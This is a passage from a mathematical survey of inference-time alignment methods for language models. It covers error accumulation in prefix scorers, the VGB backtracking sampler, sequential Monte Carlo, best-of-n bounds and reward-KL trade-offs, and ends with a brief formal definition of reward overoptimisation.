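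Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, extend the limits to generators that can draw a next token without being able to compute its probability. If factoring is hard, no fast generator of this kind that carries only the visible text from one step to the next can write a random number followed by its prime factors, although it can easily write the factors first and then their product. A generator with $k$ bits of private memory can do more, but Arnon and colleagues show that a generator without memory can imitate it by being about $2^k$ times larger, so a small memory makes no fundamental difference.

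Arnon and colleagues credit Fortnow with a proof that next-token probabilities can be computed quickly if and only if one can quickly compute the cumulative probability of all texts up to a given one in dictionary order. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) explains how to get next-token probabilities from the cumulative ones. Texts with a common prefix sit next to each other in dictionary order, so subtracting two cumulative values gives the probability of the prefix, and the ratio of two prefix probabilities gives the probability of the next token. In the two-token example, the tilted probability up to and including ab is 0.375. The responses that start with b make up the remaining 0.625, which is the probability that the exact rule gave to a first b. For an arbitrary neural reward model, no comparable shortcut to the cumulative values is known.

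Applying a reward to a language model gives a distribution of the same form as these hard distributions. Lin and colleagues also study residual energy-based models, which multiply a base model's probability by the exponential of a learned whole-text score, exactly as tilting does. On three text datasets and with two architectures, the added score improved the base model's fit to held-out text slightly but significantly. In their pilot runs, energy-based models without a base model did worse than ordinary language models. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves the corresponding limit for a hard filter, which is a reward of zero for accepted texts and minus infinity for the rest. Unless P equals NP, there is a fast base model and a fast yes-or-no check such that no fast next-token model produces exactly the texts that the base model can write and the check accepts.

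Ordinary rewards are finite, and their effect on the first token can be negligible. Suppose the base model answers a formula of 100 variables with random true and false values, exactly one assignment satisfies the formula, and the reward is 1 for that assignment and 0 for all others. At $\beta = 0.1$, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ after the prompt exceeds 1 by less than $10^{-25}$. The exact next-token rule at the first step is then practically the base model's, so ignoring the reward there does no harm. $\beta$ would have to fall to about 0.014 for the satisfying assignment to reach a probability of one half, and the tilted distribution would then be about 34 nats from the base model.

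With rewards between 0 and $B$, one can also estimate the average by sampling completions from the base model. The number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy grows at most in proportion to $\exp(B/\beta)$, regardless of response length. Soft values are therefore hard to estimate when the reward, relative to $\beta$, strongly favours completions that the base model almost never writes, and a long response alone does not make the estimate intractable.

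## Proofs: how errors in scoring unfinished text build up

The exact next-token rule needs $M(s)$, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the base model's completions of each prefix $s$. In practice, a developer has only an estimate $\hat M(s)$ from a trained prefix scorer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) studies how errors in this estimate affect finished responses. Generation uses the scorer at every token, so an error that hardly matters in a short response can seriously damage a long one.

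The weight of a finished response $y$ is $w(y) = \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Hard constraints fit the same formulas, with weight 1 for every allowed response and 0 for the rest.

### What a perfect prefix scorer saves

A program can sample from the tilted distribution without scoring any prefixes. In whole-response rejection sampling, it draws a complete response from the base model and accepts it with probability $w(y)/w_{\max}$, where $w_{\max}$ is the highest weight of any response. Otherwise it starts again. The accepted responses follow $\pi^*$ exactly. Since the program accepts a fraction $Z/w_{\max}$ of its draws, it needs $w_{\max}/Z$ of them on average. This number is the coverage, the largest ratio between the probability the target gives a response and the probability the base model gives it:

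$$C_{\text{seq}} = \max_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the earlier two-token example, the response bb has probability 0.40 under the target and 0.04 under the base model. The coverage is 10, so the program generates ten responses, or 20 tokens, for each one it accepts.

With exact prefix scores, the program can reject single tokens instead. After a prefix $s$, it draws a token $v$ from the base model and accepts it with probability proportional to $M(s,v)$. A response of $T$ tokens takes at most $C_{\text{tok}} \times T$ token draws on average, where the token-level coverage $C_{\text{tok}}$ is the largest value of $\pi^*(v \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)$ over all prefixes and tokens. In the two-token example, $C_{\text{tok}}$ is 6.4 and the program draws 5.9 tokens on average instead of 20.

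The gap can grow exponentially with response length. Suppose the base model chooses between two tokens with equal probability at each position, and only one response of $T$ tokens has a nonzero weight. Each correct token has probability 1 under the target and 1/2 under the base model, so the token-level coverage is 2. The whole response has base probability $2^{-T}$, so its coverage is $2^T$. At 100 tokens, the method that draws complete responses needs about $10^{30}$ of them, while the method that draws individual tokens needs about 200 draws.

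No algorithm can avoid the first source of extra computation if it has access only to the base model's samples and the rewards of finished responses. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with a uniform base model and high rewards for a random fraction $10/C$ of all responses. An algorithm that scores fewer than $C/40$ responses has at most one chance in four of finding a high-reward response. If it finds none, it has the same information as if every reward were zero, so it cannot sample correctly in both cases.

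The token-level draw count assumes that the program knows how high the scores can go after each prefix. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the count when the program uses one acceptance threshold for every prefix. If $r/\beta$ lies between $-B$ and $B$, the bound is $e^{2B}$ draws per token, or about 400 for $B = 3$. With a small vocabulary, the program can avoid rejection by scoring every candidate token and sampling from the normalised products.

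### A ten per cent error at every token

In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes $T$ letters, each of them a, b or c with equal probability. A response has weight 1 if it contains no c and weight 0 otherwise, so the target is uniform over all strings of $T$ a's and b's. For a prefix without a c, $M(s)$ is $2/3$ raised to the number of letters still to come.

Suppose the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in the letter a by a factor of $1+e$ and is otherwise exact. The next-token rule never writes a c, but it writes an a with probability $(1+e)/(2+e)$ instead of 1/2. With $e = 0.1$, this probability is 0.524. The bias is impossible to notice from one letter, but the excess of a's grows in proportion to $T$, while the standard deviation of their number grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

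| Length $T$ | Expected excess of a's | In standard deviations | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 4.8 | 0.98 | 11 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. At 10,000 letters, the biased rule and the target produce almost entirely different texts, although no score is wrong by more than 10%.

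The next-token rule shows why the errors accumulate. With estimated scores, it gives a response the probability

$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\frac{\hat M(y_{\le t})}{N(y_{<t})}, \qquad N(s) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\,\hat M(s,v)$$

When the scores are exact, $N(s) = M(s)$, so each numerator cancels against the next denominator and only $w(y)/Z$ remains. In the three-letter example they don't cancel, because $N(s)$ is 1.05 times the true value while the score is either exact or 1.1 times the true value. Each a leaves a factor of $1.1/1.05 \approx 1.048$, and each b leaves a factor of $1/1.05 \approx 0.952$.

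For any scorer whose values are always within a factor $\kappa$ of the truth, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) \le 2T\log\kappa \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le T\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$$

The first inequality restates the earlier $2T$ bound on logit errors. It is very loose in the three-letter example: at 1,000 letters, the bound is 191 nats, but the actual divergence is 1.1. For small errors in this example, the divergence per letter is about $e^2/8$, so halving the scorer's error cuts the divergence to about a quarter. To keep the excess of a's near half a standard deviation, $e$ must shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, to 1% at 10,000 letters.

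Madhow and colleagues bound the total variation using average errors instead of worst-case ones. At each step, they compute the root-mean-square error of $\log \hat M$ over prefixes generated by the base model. They then add the squares of these errors over all steps, take the square root, and multiply by $e^{2B}/2$. An error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps gives a bound of 0.37 when $B = 1$. When $B = 3$, the bound is 20, which is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1. The square root matches the growth in the three-letter example, but the multiplier makes the bound useless when $\beta$ is small.

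### Scorers that do not amplify errors

Rohatgi and colleagues call a scorer consistent if $\hat M(s) = N(s)$ everywhere, meaning that each prefix's score is the average score of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. A consistent scorer gives the exact scores for another reward $\hat r$, defined by $\exp(\hat r/\beta) = \hat M$ on finished responses. The factors therefore cancel again, and the next-token rule samples exactly from the tilted distribution for $\hat r$. If the scores are within a factor $\kappa$ of the truth, the total variation distance between this distribution and the true tilted distribution is at most $\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$ at any response length. For $\kappa = 1.1$, the bound is 0.44.

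A developer can get a consistent scorer by training a second language model $\tilde\pi$ and scoring each prefix by the ratio $\tilde\pi(s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$, the same ratio that gives the DPO reward. Fitting a scorer by regression does not ensure consistency. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this difference explains an experimental result in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024), where scorers defined by such a ratio guided the choice of single tokens better than explicitly trained ones.

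The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it looks, because every next-token rule, including the biased rule in the three-letter example, corresponds to a consistent scorer. The biased rule's scorer is much less accurate, and at 10,000 letters its score for a response with equal numbers of a's and b's is too low by a factor of about 85,000. A $\kappa$ close to 1 therefore requires a second language model whose probabilities are accurate for whole responses, which is much harder to achieve than probabilities that are nearly right at each token.

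### A scorer that lags one token behind

Scoring errors can cause problems even when they favour neither token. In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and $\beta = 1/T$. Under the target distribution, each token is a 1 with probability 0.73. The scorer gives each prefix the exact score of the same prefix without its last token.

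All the candidates for the next token then receive the same score, so the rule reproduces the base model. The mean reward is 0.50 instead of 0.73, and the objective $J$ is 0.50 instead of 0.62, even though every score is within a factor of 1.86 of the true value. The scores at the next position do depend on whether the previous token was a good choice, but a program that can only append tokens cannot go back and change that token.

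### A random walk that can delete tokens

The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose is to let the program go back. Their algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), treats all possible prefixes as a tree. The empty response is the root, each added token leads to a branch, and the finished responses are the leaves. From a prefix $s$, the program chooses among these moves:

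- append the token $v$, with weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\,\hat M(s,v)$
- delete the last token, with weight $\hat M(s)$

Appending uses the same weights as the ordinary next-token rule. At the root the program can only append, and at a leaf it can only delete. Half the time it doesn't move, which is a standard way to ensure that the walk settles into a stable distribution. After a fixed number of steps, the program returns its current position if that is a finished response, and otherwise runs again.

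We can find the walk's long-run distribution by giving each connection in the tree a weight. The connection between $s$ and $s,v$ has weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s,v)\,\hat M(s,v)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s,v)$ is the probability that the base model's response begins with $s,v$. Multiplying the move weights at $s$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$ gives the weights of the connections at $s$. VGB therefore chooses each connection in proportion to its weight, and in the long run it visits each position in proportion to the total weight of the connections at that position.

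A finished response has only one connection. If the program uses the true weight $w(y)$ there instead of an estimate, the connection's weight is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$, which is proportional to $\pi^*(y)$. Errors at unfinished prefixes change how much time the walk spends inside the tree, but not the relative frequencies of finished responses.

This holds in the two-token example even when the scorer gives every unfinished response a score of zero, so that $\hat M = 1$ after the first token. With this scorer and no backtracking, bb had probability 0.256 instead of 0.40. With VGB, the weights of the four leaves are 0.30, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.64, so bb has probability 0.64/1.6 = 0.40 among finished responses. When the program moves from the prefix a, it deletes the a 50% of the time. It deletes an initial b only 29% of the time, because the high weight of bb makes the forward move more likely.

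Backtracking also helps the lagging scorer. In the middle of a response, VGB deletes the last token in 65% of its moves when that token is 0, but in only 41% when it is 1.

VGB extends a walk that Sinclair and Jerrum designed in 1989 to turn approximate counts of a problem's solutions into random samples of them. Their walk corresponds to a uniform base model with weights of 0 and 1.

### What the guarantee requires

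The main theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues assumes that every prefix score is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth and that the program has access to the true reward of each finished response. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the walk then comes close to its long-run distribution in about $T^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ steps. It ends on a finished response with probability at least of order $1/T$, so the program may have to repeat the run about $T$ times, which brings the total to order $T^3$ steps. Making the walk stay longer at the leaves reduces this to $T^2$, which may be the limit for algorithms of this type. For a response of 1,000 tokens, $T^2$ is a million steps, while the ordinary rule takes 1,000.

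The condition on finished responses is easy to meet when the target is the tilted distribution for a given reward model, because one pass through that model returns the exact reward. The algorithm doesn't correct errors in how the reward model scores quality. If the scores for finished responses are also estimates, the walk samples from the tilted distribution for those estimates, so their errors remain but don't multiply with response length.

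The condition on unfinished responses is much more demanding. Training by regression usually limits the average error over prefixes generated by the base model, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that this guarantee can be useless. In their counterexample, only responses whose first half is all zeros have positive weight, and the target gives at least half its probability to one secret second half. The scorer is exact on the first half, but its scores on the second half don't depend on the secret. Its average error under the base model is only about $2^{-T/2}$, because the base model almost never generates the right first half. Yet no algorithm that relies on the scorer can find the secret. The large multiplier in the bound of Madhow and colleagues reflects the same difficulty, since an error that is small on average under the base model can be large on texts that are likely under the target.

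A weaker condition is enough for a weaker guarantee. If the ratios $\hat M/M$ and $M/\hat M$ both average at most $1+\varepsilon$ over prefixes from the target, then for all but a fraction $\delta$ of the target's probability mass, VGB gives each response at least $\delta/(48T(1+\varepsilon)^2)$ of its correct probability. This guarantee requires about $T^5$ steps and does not use the true final rewards. At 1,000 tokens with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guaranteed share is about one part in 580,000, so the result mainly rules out exponentially small shares. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when ordinary training produces scorers that satisfy either condition.

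### Tests on brackets and Python

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first finished response, which saves time but can bias the result. On the three-letter task, with trained scorers and responses of 5 to 10 letters, VGB stayed closer to the target than token-by-token sampling, and the difference grew with length. The scorer lagged in a second synthetic task, where every fourth or fifth token was a check digit computed from the tokens before it. The trained scorer learned to recognise a wrong digit well before it learned to predict one, and during that phase of training VGB found correct responses in less running time.

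The bracket tests used a small transformer trained on balanced strings of 32 round and square brackets, 80% of them square. The model had to complete an unusual prefix of 16 round brackets. The scorer was trained on 10,000 of the base model's completions, and each method generated 3,000 completions without access to the true rewards. Block best-of-n draws several short continuations at a time and keeps the one with the highest score, while block rejection sampling picks one with probability proportional to its score.

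| Method | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Block rejection sampling, 32 candidates of 8 tokens | 69.3% | 132 | 544 |
| Block best-of-n, 8 candidates of 1 token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Block best-of-n was slightly more accurate than VGB but kept producing the same few answers. The momentum version of VGB makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which cut the number of steps to a fifth.

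A program that can check finished strings can ensure accuracy by retrying token-by-token sampling until a string passes. A second bracket test therefore gave the methods the true final rewards and measured how closely the positions of opening brackets matched the target. Over 12 unusual prefixes, the average error was 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for token-by-token sampling, and VGB did better on every prefix. The momentum version lost this advantage. Whole-response rejection sampling, which has no bias, took 604 steps on average against 416 for VGB, so at 17 tokens backtracking saved only about a third of the steps. In theory, the saving should be much larger for longer responses, but the bracket tests did not include any.

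The Python test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, to write test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. VGB matched the target's distribution of list lengths better, with an error of 70 (standard error 8) against 92 (standard error 7) for token-by-token sampling. The two methods were about equal in the types of items and the variety of lists. In a separate comparison of accuracy, VGB did better when the scorer used an average of the hidden states at all generated tokens, but not when it used only the last one. Reward models usually use only the last hidden state, so backtracking may not help with a scorer built the same way.

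Rohatgi and colleagues also tried VGB without a trained scorer, by asking the same model for a sentence without the letter e. The standard method blocks any token that contains the letter, and one of its outputs met the rule by misspelling "hamburgers" as "hamburgars". VGB used the same check but could go back and rephrase, and a GPT-4o-mini judge rated VGB's sentences as more coherent.

### Keeping many prefixes at once

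Another way to recover from a bad token is beam search, which extends a fixed number of unfinished responses, or prefixes, and keeps those with the highest scores. Rohatgi and colleagues show that it can fail even with exact soft values. In their example, responses that begin with 1 always get a reward of 0.5. Responses that begin with 0 get 1 if their entire second half is zeros, and 0 otherwise. At the chosen $\beta$, the opening 1 has about twice the average weight of the opening 0, so beam search discards every prefix that begins with 0, and its final response gets a reward of 0.5. Sampling from the tilted distribution keeps the opening 0 a third of the time and gets an average reward of about 0.67. For responses of 100 tokens, beam search would have to keep more than $2^{49}$ prefixes to avoid the mistake.

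Sequential Monte Carlo keeps prefixes at random, in proportion to their weights. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use a version that computes the intermediate weights with a learned prefix scorer, called a twist function. In its simplest form, the program extends each of $K$ prefixes by one token from the base model and gives the extended prefix the weight $\hat M(s,v)/\hat M(s)$. It then draws $K$ prefixes from these with replacement, so high-weight prefixes tend to be duplicated and low-weight ones dropped. At the last token, the true weight $w(y)$ replaces the estimate in the numerator.

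When these ratios are multiplied along a response, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving $w(y)/\hat M(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty response. With enough prefixes, the final sample therefore follows the tilted distribution even if the twist function is wrong.

A better twist function reduces the number of prefixes needed. In the two-token example with 1,000 prefixes, a twist function that is constant until the last token leaves about 400 prefixes that begin with b, of which 40 become bb. The final resampling turns these 40 into about 400 copies. With exact values of $M$, the program resamples after the first token and has about 625 prefixes that begin with b, of which 62 or 63 become bb. When responses are long and rewards are rare, the constant twist function might leave no rewarded response to copy.

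The exact twist function is proportional to the ratio between a prefix's probability under the target and its probability under the base model. Zhao and colleagues draw on methods for estimating such ratios in their training procedure, contrastive twist learning. They also use the weights to measure how far any sampler is from the target. Given an estimate of $\log Z$ and a measured value of the objective $J$, the earlier formula for $J$ yields an estimate of the KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Sequential Monte Carlo gives a lower bound on $\log Z$, and an upper bound when an exact sample from the target is available.

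Resampling can only copy prefixes that are still in the collection. If none of the $K$ prefixes contains the right opening, the program cannot return to it, whereas VGB can delete text all the way back to the start. Madhow and colleagues note that existing analyses of sequential Monte Carlo require $K$ to grow without limit. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether a practical number of prefixes can match VGB's guarantees.

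## Proofs: what best-of-n sampling does to the output

Backtracking and resampling correct errors caused by faulty prefix scores, but they take extra steps. Best-of-n sampling needs no prefix scores because it leaves the base model's generation loop unchanged and scores only finished responses.

Best-of-$n$ sampling scores each response once, after it is finished, so errors in the reward model cannot build up over hundreds of tokens. It also has no $\beta$ to set, only $n$. The drawback is that the reward cannot influence a response while the base model is writing it, so all of the improvement comes from choosing among the base model's samples.

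### The distribution of the winner

Suppose that no two different responses to a prompt have the same reward. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh response from the base model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ exactly when all $n$ draws score no higher, which has probability $F(y)^n$. Likewise, the winner scores strictly lower with probability $F^-(y)^n$. The difference is the probability that $y$ itself wins, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show:

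$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

For example, suppose three responses, ordered from worst to best, have base probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Their values of $F$ are 0.3, 0.9 and 1. Best-of-4 returns the worst response with probability $0.3^4 \approx 0.008$, the middle one with probability $0.9^4 - 0.3^4 \approx 0.648$, and the best one with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.344$.

Best-of-$n$ sampling can make a response at most $n$ times as probable as it was under the base model, because the program draws only $n$ responses. The best response comes close to this limit when it is rare, but falls well short when $n$ is large enough for the program to draw it repeatedly.

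In the two-token example, bb is the only response with a high reward, and the other three tie. The program returns bb when at least one of the $n$ draws is bb, which happens with probability $1 - 0.96^n$.

| $n$ | Probability of bb | True KL (nats) | $\log n - (n-1)/n$ | True win rate | $n/(n+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.151 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.555 | 0.800 |
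| 13 | 0.412 | 0.67 | 1.64 | 0.686 | 0.929 |
| 100 | 0.983 | 3.08 | 3.62 | 0.972 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 3.22 | 5.91 | 0.980 | 0.999 |

The base model writes bb only one time in 25, and earlier draws don't make later ones more likely to be bb. Best-of-4 therefore returns bb about 15% of the time, and it takes 13 samples to pass the 40% that the exact next-token rule reaches with a single response. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* that best-of-n does not actively explore for better responses. If the base model writes the best response one time in a million, best-of-n needs about 693,000 draws for an even chance of returning it.

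### Win rate and KL divergence

The last four columns of the table compare the true values with two simple formulas used throughout the literature. The first formula, $n/(n+1)$, is for the win rate, the probability that the best-of-n response scores higher than one fresh response from the base model, with a tie counted as half a win. Suppose we draw $n+1$ responses from the base model and set one aside as the opponent. If there are no ties, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The opponent therefore has the highest score with probability $1/(n+1)$, and best-of-n wins with probability $n/(n+1)$.

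The second formula is for the KL divergence from the base model. Let $u$ be the rank of a response, meaning the share of the base model's responses that score below it. If every single response is very improbable, the rank of a fresh draw is practically uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's rank is the largest of $n$ such numbers, which has density $n u^{n-1}$. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response with rank $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the winner's average of the logarithm of this factor:

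$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log n + (n-1)\log u\big] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the winner. Neither formula contains the reward, the prompt or the length of the response. The KL divergence grows slowly with $n$, reaching 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the second formula, which many papers treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. A response with a sizeable probability covers an interval of ranks, and the formula counts movement within that interval as drift even though the text stays the same. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same bound through the data-processing inequality, the rule that merging outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence.

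The size of the gap depends on how often the program draws the same response twice. If no response has a base probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is about 0.00002 nats for $\delta = 10^{-9}$ and $n = 100$. If $\varepsilon$ is the base probability of the best response and $n\varepsilon$ is much larger than 1, the gap is roughly $\log(n\varepsilon)$ or more. It grows without limit because the formula keeps rising with $n$, while the true divergence can't exceed $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, its value when the program always returns the best response. This ceiling is $\log 25 = 3.22$ nats in the two-token example and 0.69 nats for a fair coin with a reward for heads.

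The win-rate formula is an upper bound for the same reason, but its error is at most one half. When $n$ is large, the true win rate is close to $1 - \varepsilon/2$, because the opponent ties whenever it is also the best response.

This matters in practice for short factual questions. Beirami and colleagues tested prompts from the Alpaca dataset on Gemma 9B, a small open model, and found that for prompts such as a request for the capital of France, the KL formula was loose by the time $n$ reached about 20. They propose an estimator that requires only $n$ and the winner's probability under the base model. They prove that it never exceeds the old formula and conjecture, based on tens of thousands of random numerical trials, that it doesn't underestimate the true divergence on average. Published comparisons that used the old formula overstated how far best-of-n drifts from the base model, so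 the true trade-off between reward and drift is at least as good as they reported.

Instead of drawing a fixed number $n$ of responses, the program can draw until one reaches a score threshold, a method Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a fraction $w$ of the base model's responses reach the threshold, this takes $1/w$ draws on average and has a win rate of $1 - w/2$ and a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$. With $w = 0.1$, the program needs 10 draws on average for a win rate of 0.95, and the KL divergence is 2.30 nats. When there are no ties, best-of-n needs 19 draws for the same win rate, but its KL divergence is only 2.00 nats.

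### How close best-of-n comes to the tilted distribution

Best-of-n multiplies a response's base probability by $n u^{n-1}$, while the tilted distribution multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$. The two factors are equal for every response only if $(n-1)\log u$ equals $r/\beta$ plus a constant. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) states this condition as a theorem for a single output whose rewards are all distinct. To meet it, $u$, the share of base responses that score below $r$, must grow exponentially with $r$ at the rate $1/((n-1)\beta)$, up to a maximum reward. There is no general reason for a reward model's scores to follow that curve.

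For any other reward, best-of-n depends on the order of the scores, while the tilted distribution depends on their size. In the two-token example with ties broken at random, best-of-13 is exactly a tilted distribution, in which bb has weight 16.8 instead of 16. If the rewards of aa, ab and ba are instead a millionth apart, in ascending order, the tilted distribution barely changes, but best-of-13 returns ba 59% of the time and almost never returns aa or ab. This raises its KL divergence from 0.67 to 1.24 nats, while its mean reward stays practically the same.

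Such cases may be uncommon, and the loss is often small. Beirami and colleagues plot the earlier three-response example and find that best-of-n and the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence are very close, although the distributions themselves can look quite different. The calculation for $n = 4$ agrees. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.445 nats, and the distribution with the highest win rate at that divergence is a tilted one:

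| Distribution | Worst | Middle | Best | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.008 | 0.648 | 0.344 | 0.717 |
| Tilted, same KL | 0.041 | 0.552 | 0.408 | 0.724 |

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit theorem for long responses. It first shows that nearly optimal reward implies closeness to the tilted distribution. This also follows from the formula for the objective $J$. If a method drifts no further from the base model than $\pi^*$ does, and its mean reward is lower by $\epsilon$, then its KL divergence from $\pi^*$ is at most $\epsilon/\beta$. The paper then lets the response length $m$ grow while the KL budget stays at $\delta$ nats per token, and sets $n = \exp(m\delta)$. In this limit, best-of-n earns the same reward as the tilted distribution with that budget, so the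 two distributions are close. In an example with three possible tokens, $m = 10$ and $n \approx 3$, the average mix of tokens in the winner is already very near the mix under the tilted distribution.

The proof assumes that the base model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum of single-token scores. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not reflect real models. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax them by using a Markov chain, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and a reward summed over neighbouring states of the chain. They prove that the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by the length, goes to zero, so the total divergence can still grow, but only more slowly than the length.

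Best-of-n is attractive because the exact next-token rule is usually hard to compute, but in both of these settings it is easy. When the reward is a sum over independent tokens, the rule reweights each token by its own score. For a Markov chain, a series of matrix products computes the average weight $M$ for every state. Guided decoding would therefore be exact and take little computation in these models, while the $n$ required for best-of-n grows exponentially with response length. At 0.1 nats per token, the theorem requires about 22,000 draws for 100 tokens and about $10^{43}$ for 1,000. The result explains why best-of-n makes good use of a given KL divergence, but reaching a large divergence still takes an impractical number of draws.

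Soft best-of-n converges to the tilted distribution as $n$ grows, without any assumption about the tokens. It draws $n$ finished responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the distribution of this output is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\beta))/n$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, reducing this bound to 0.1 nats requires about 55,000 draws.

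### How much reward a KL budget can buy

The tilted distribution earns the highest mean reward of any distribution that stays as close to the base model. Earlier papers described this maximum with a square root: in experiments, the gain in reward grew roughly like the square root of the KL divergence, and a later proof showed that such a curve is an upper bound if the reward has thin (sub-Gaussian) tails. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the exact value:

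$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\big]$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. The result follows from $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r/\beta - \log Z$. The average of the left side over $\pi^*$ is the first KL term, and its average over the base model is the negative of the second. Subtracting the base-model average from the $\pi^*$ average cancels $\log Z$, so the sum of the two KL terms equals the difference in mean reward divided by $\beta$. In the two-token example, the divergences are 0.639 and 0.359 nats, and the gain in reward is $0.998\beta$.

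The square root formula is exact when the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$, tilting shifts their mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the base model, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For other reward distributions, the formula is approximately correct when the tilt is weak, but it fails when the rewards are skewed and the tilt is strong. In the two-token example, where a single rare response has all the reward, the formula gives a gain of $0.61\beta$, well below the true $1.00\beta$.

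The gain also equals the covariance, under the base model, between the reward and the weight $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, so a developer can estimate the best achievable trade-off before any training by scoring samples from the base model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a summarisation task and a safety task, using models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and 10,000 samples per prompt. Best-of-n, with $n$ up to 10,000, was on or near the estimated limit throughout. PPO and GRPO, a related training algorithm without a value model, stayed well below it even after a search over their settings.

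The comparison is weaker where the drift is largest. When $\beta$ is very small, the highest of the 10,000 scores dominates the estimate of the limit, so the estimate behaves much like best-of-10,000. At moderate drift, the estimates settled within about a thousand samples, so the result there is good evidence that best-of-n scores close to the limit for its KL divergence, at least when the reward model's own score is the measure of success.

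### When the reward model is wrong

So far, a higher score has meant a better response. Now let $r_{\text{true}}$ be the quality a developer wants, and let the reward model's score $r$ be an imperfect estimate of it. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest score. Best-of-10 returns such a response 0.1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns one 63% of the time. When selecting harder on $r$ lowers $r_{\text{true}}$, the effect is called reward overoptimisation or reward hacking. Later experiments measure how quality changes with $n$ for real reward models.

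Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close the mean true reward of a selected response can come to that of a better distribution $q$. They assume rewards between 0 and a known maximum $R_{\max}$, and measure the reward model's error by $\varepsilon^2$, the mean squared difference between $r$ and $r_{\text{true}}$ over the base model's responses. They measure how far $q$ is from the base model by the average coverage $C$, the mean of $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over responses from $q$. $C$ can be much smaller than the largest ratio, which determined the expected number of samples in rejection sampling. For the tilted distribution in the two-token example, the average is 4.4 and the largest ratio is 10.

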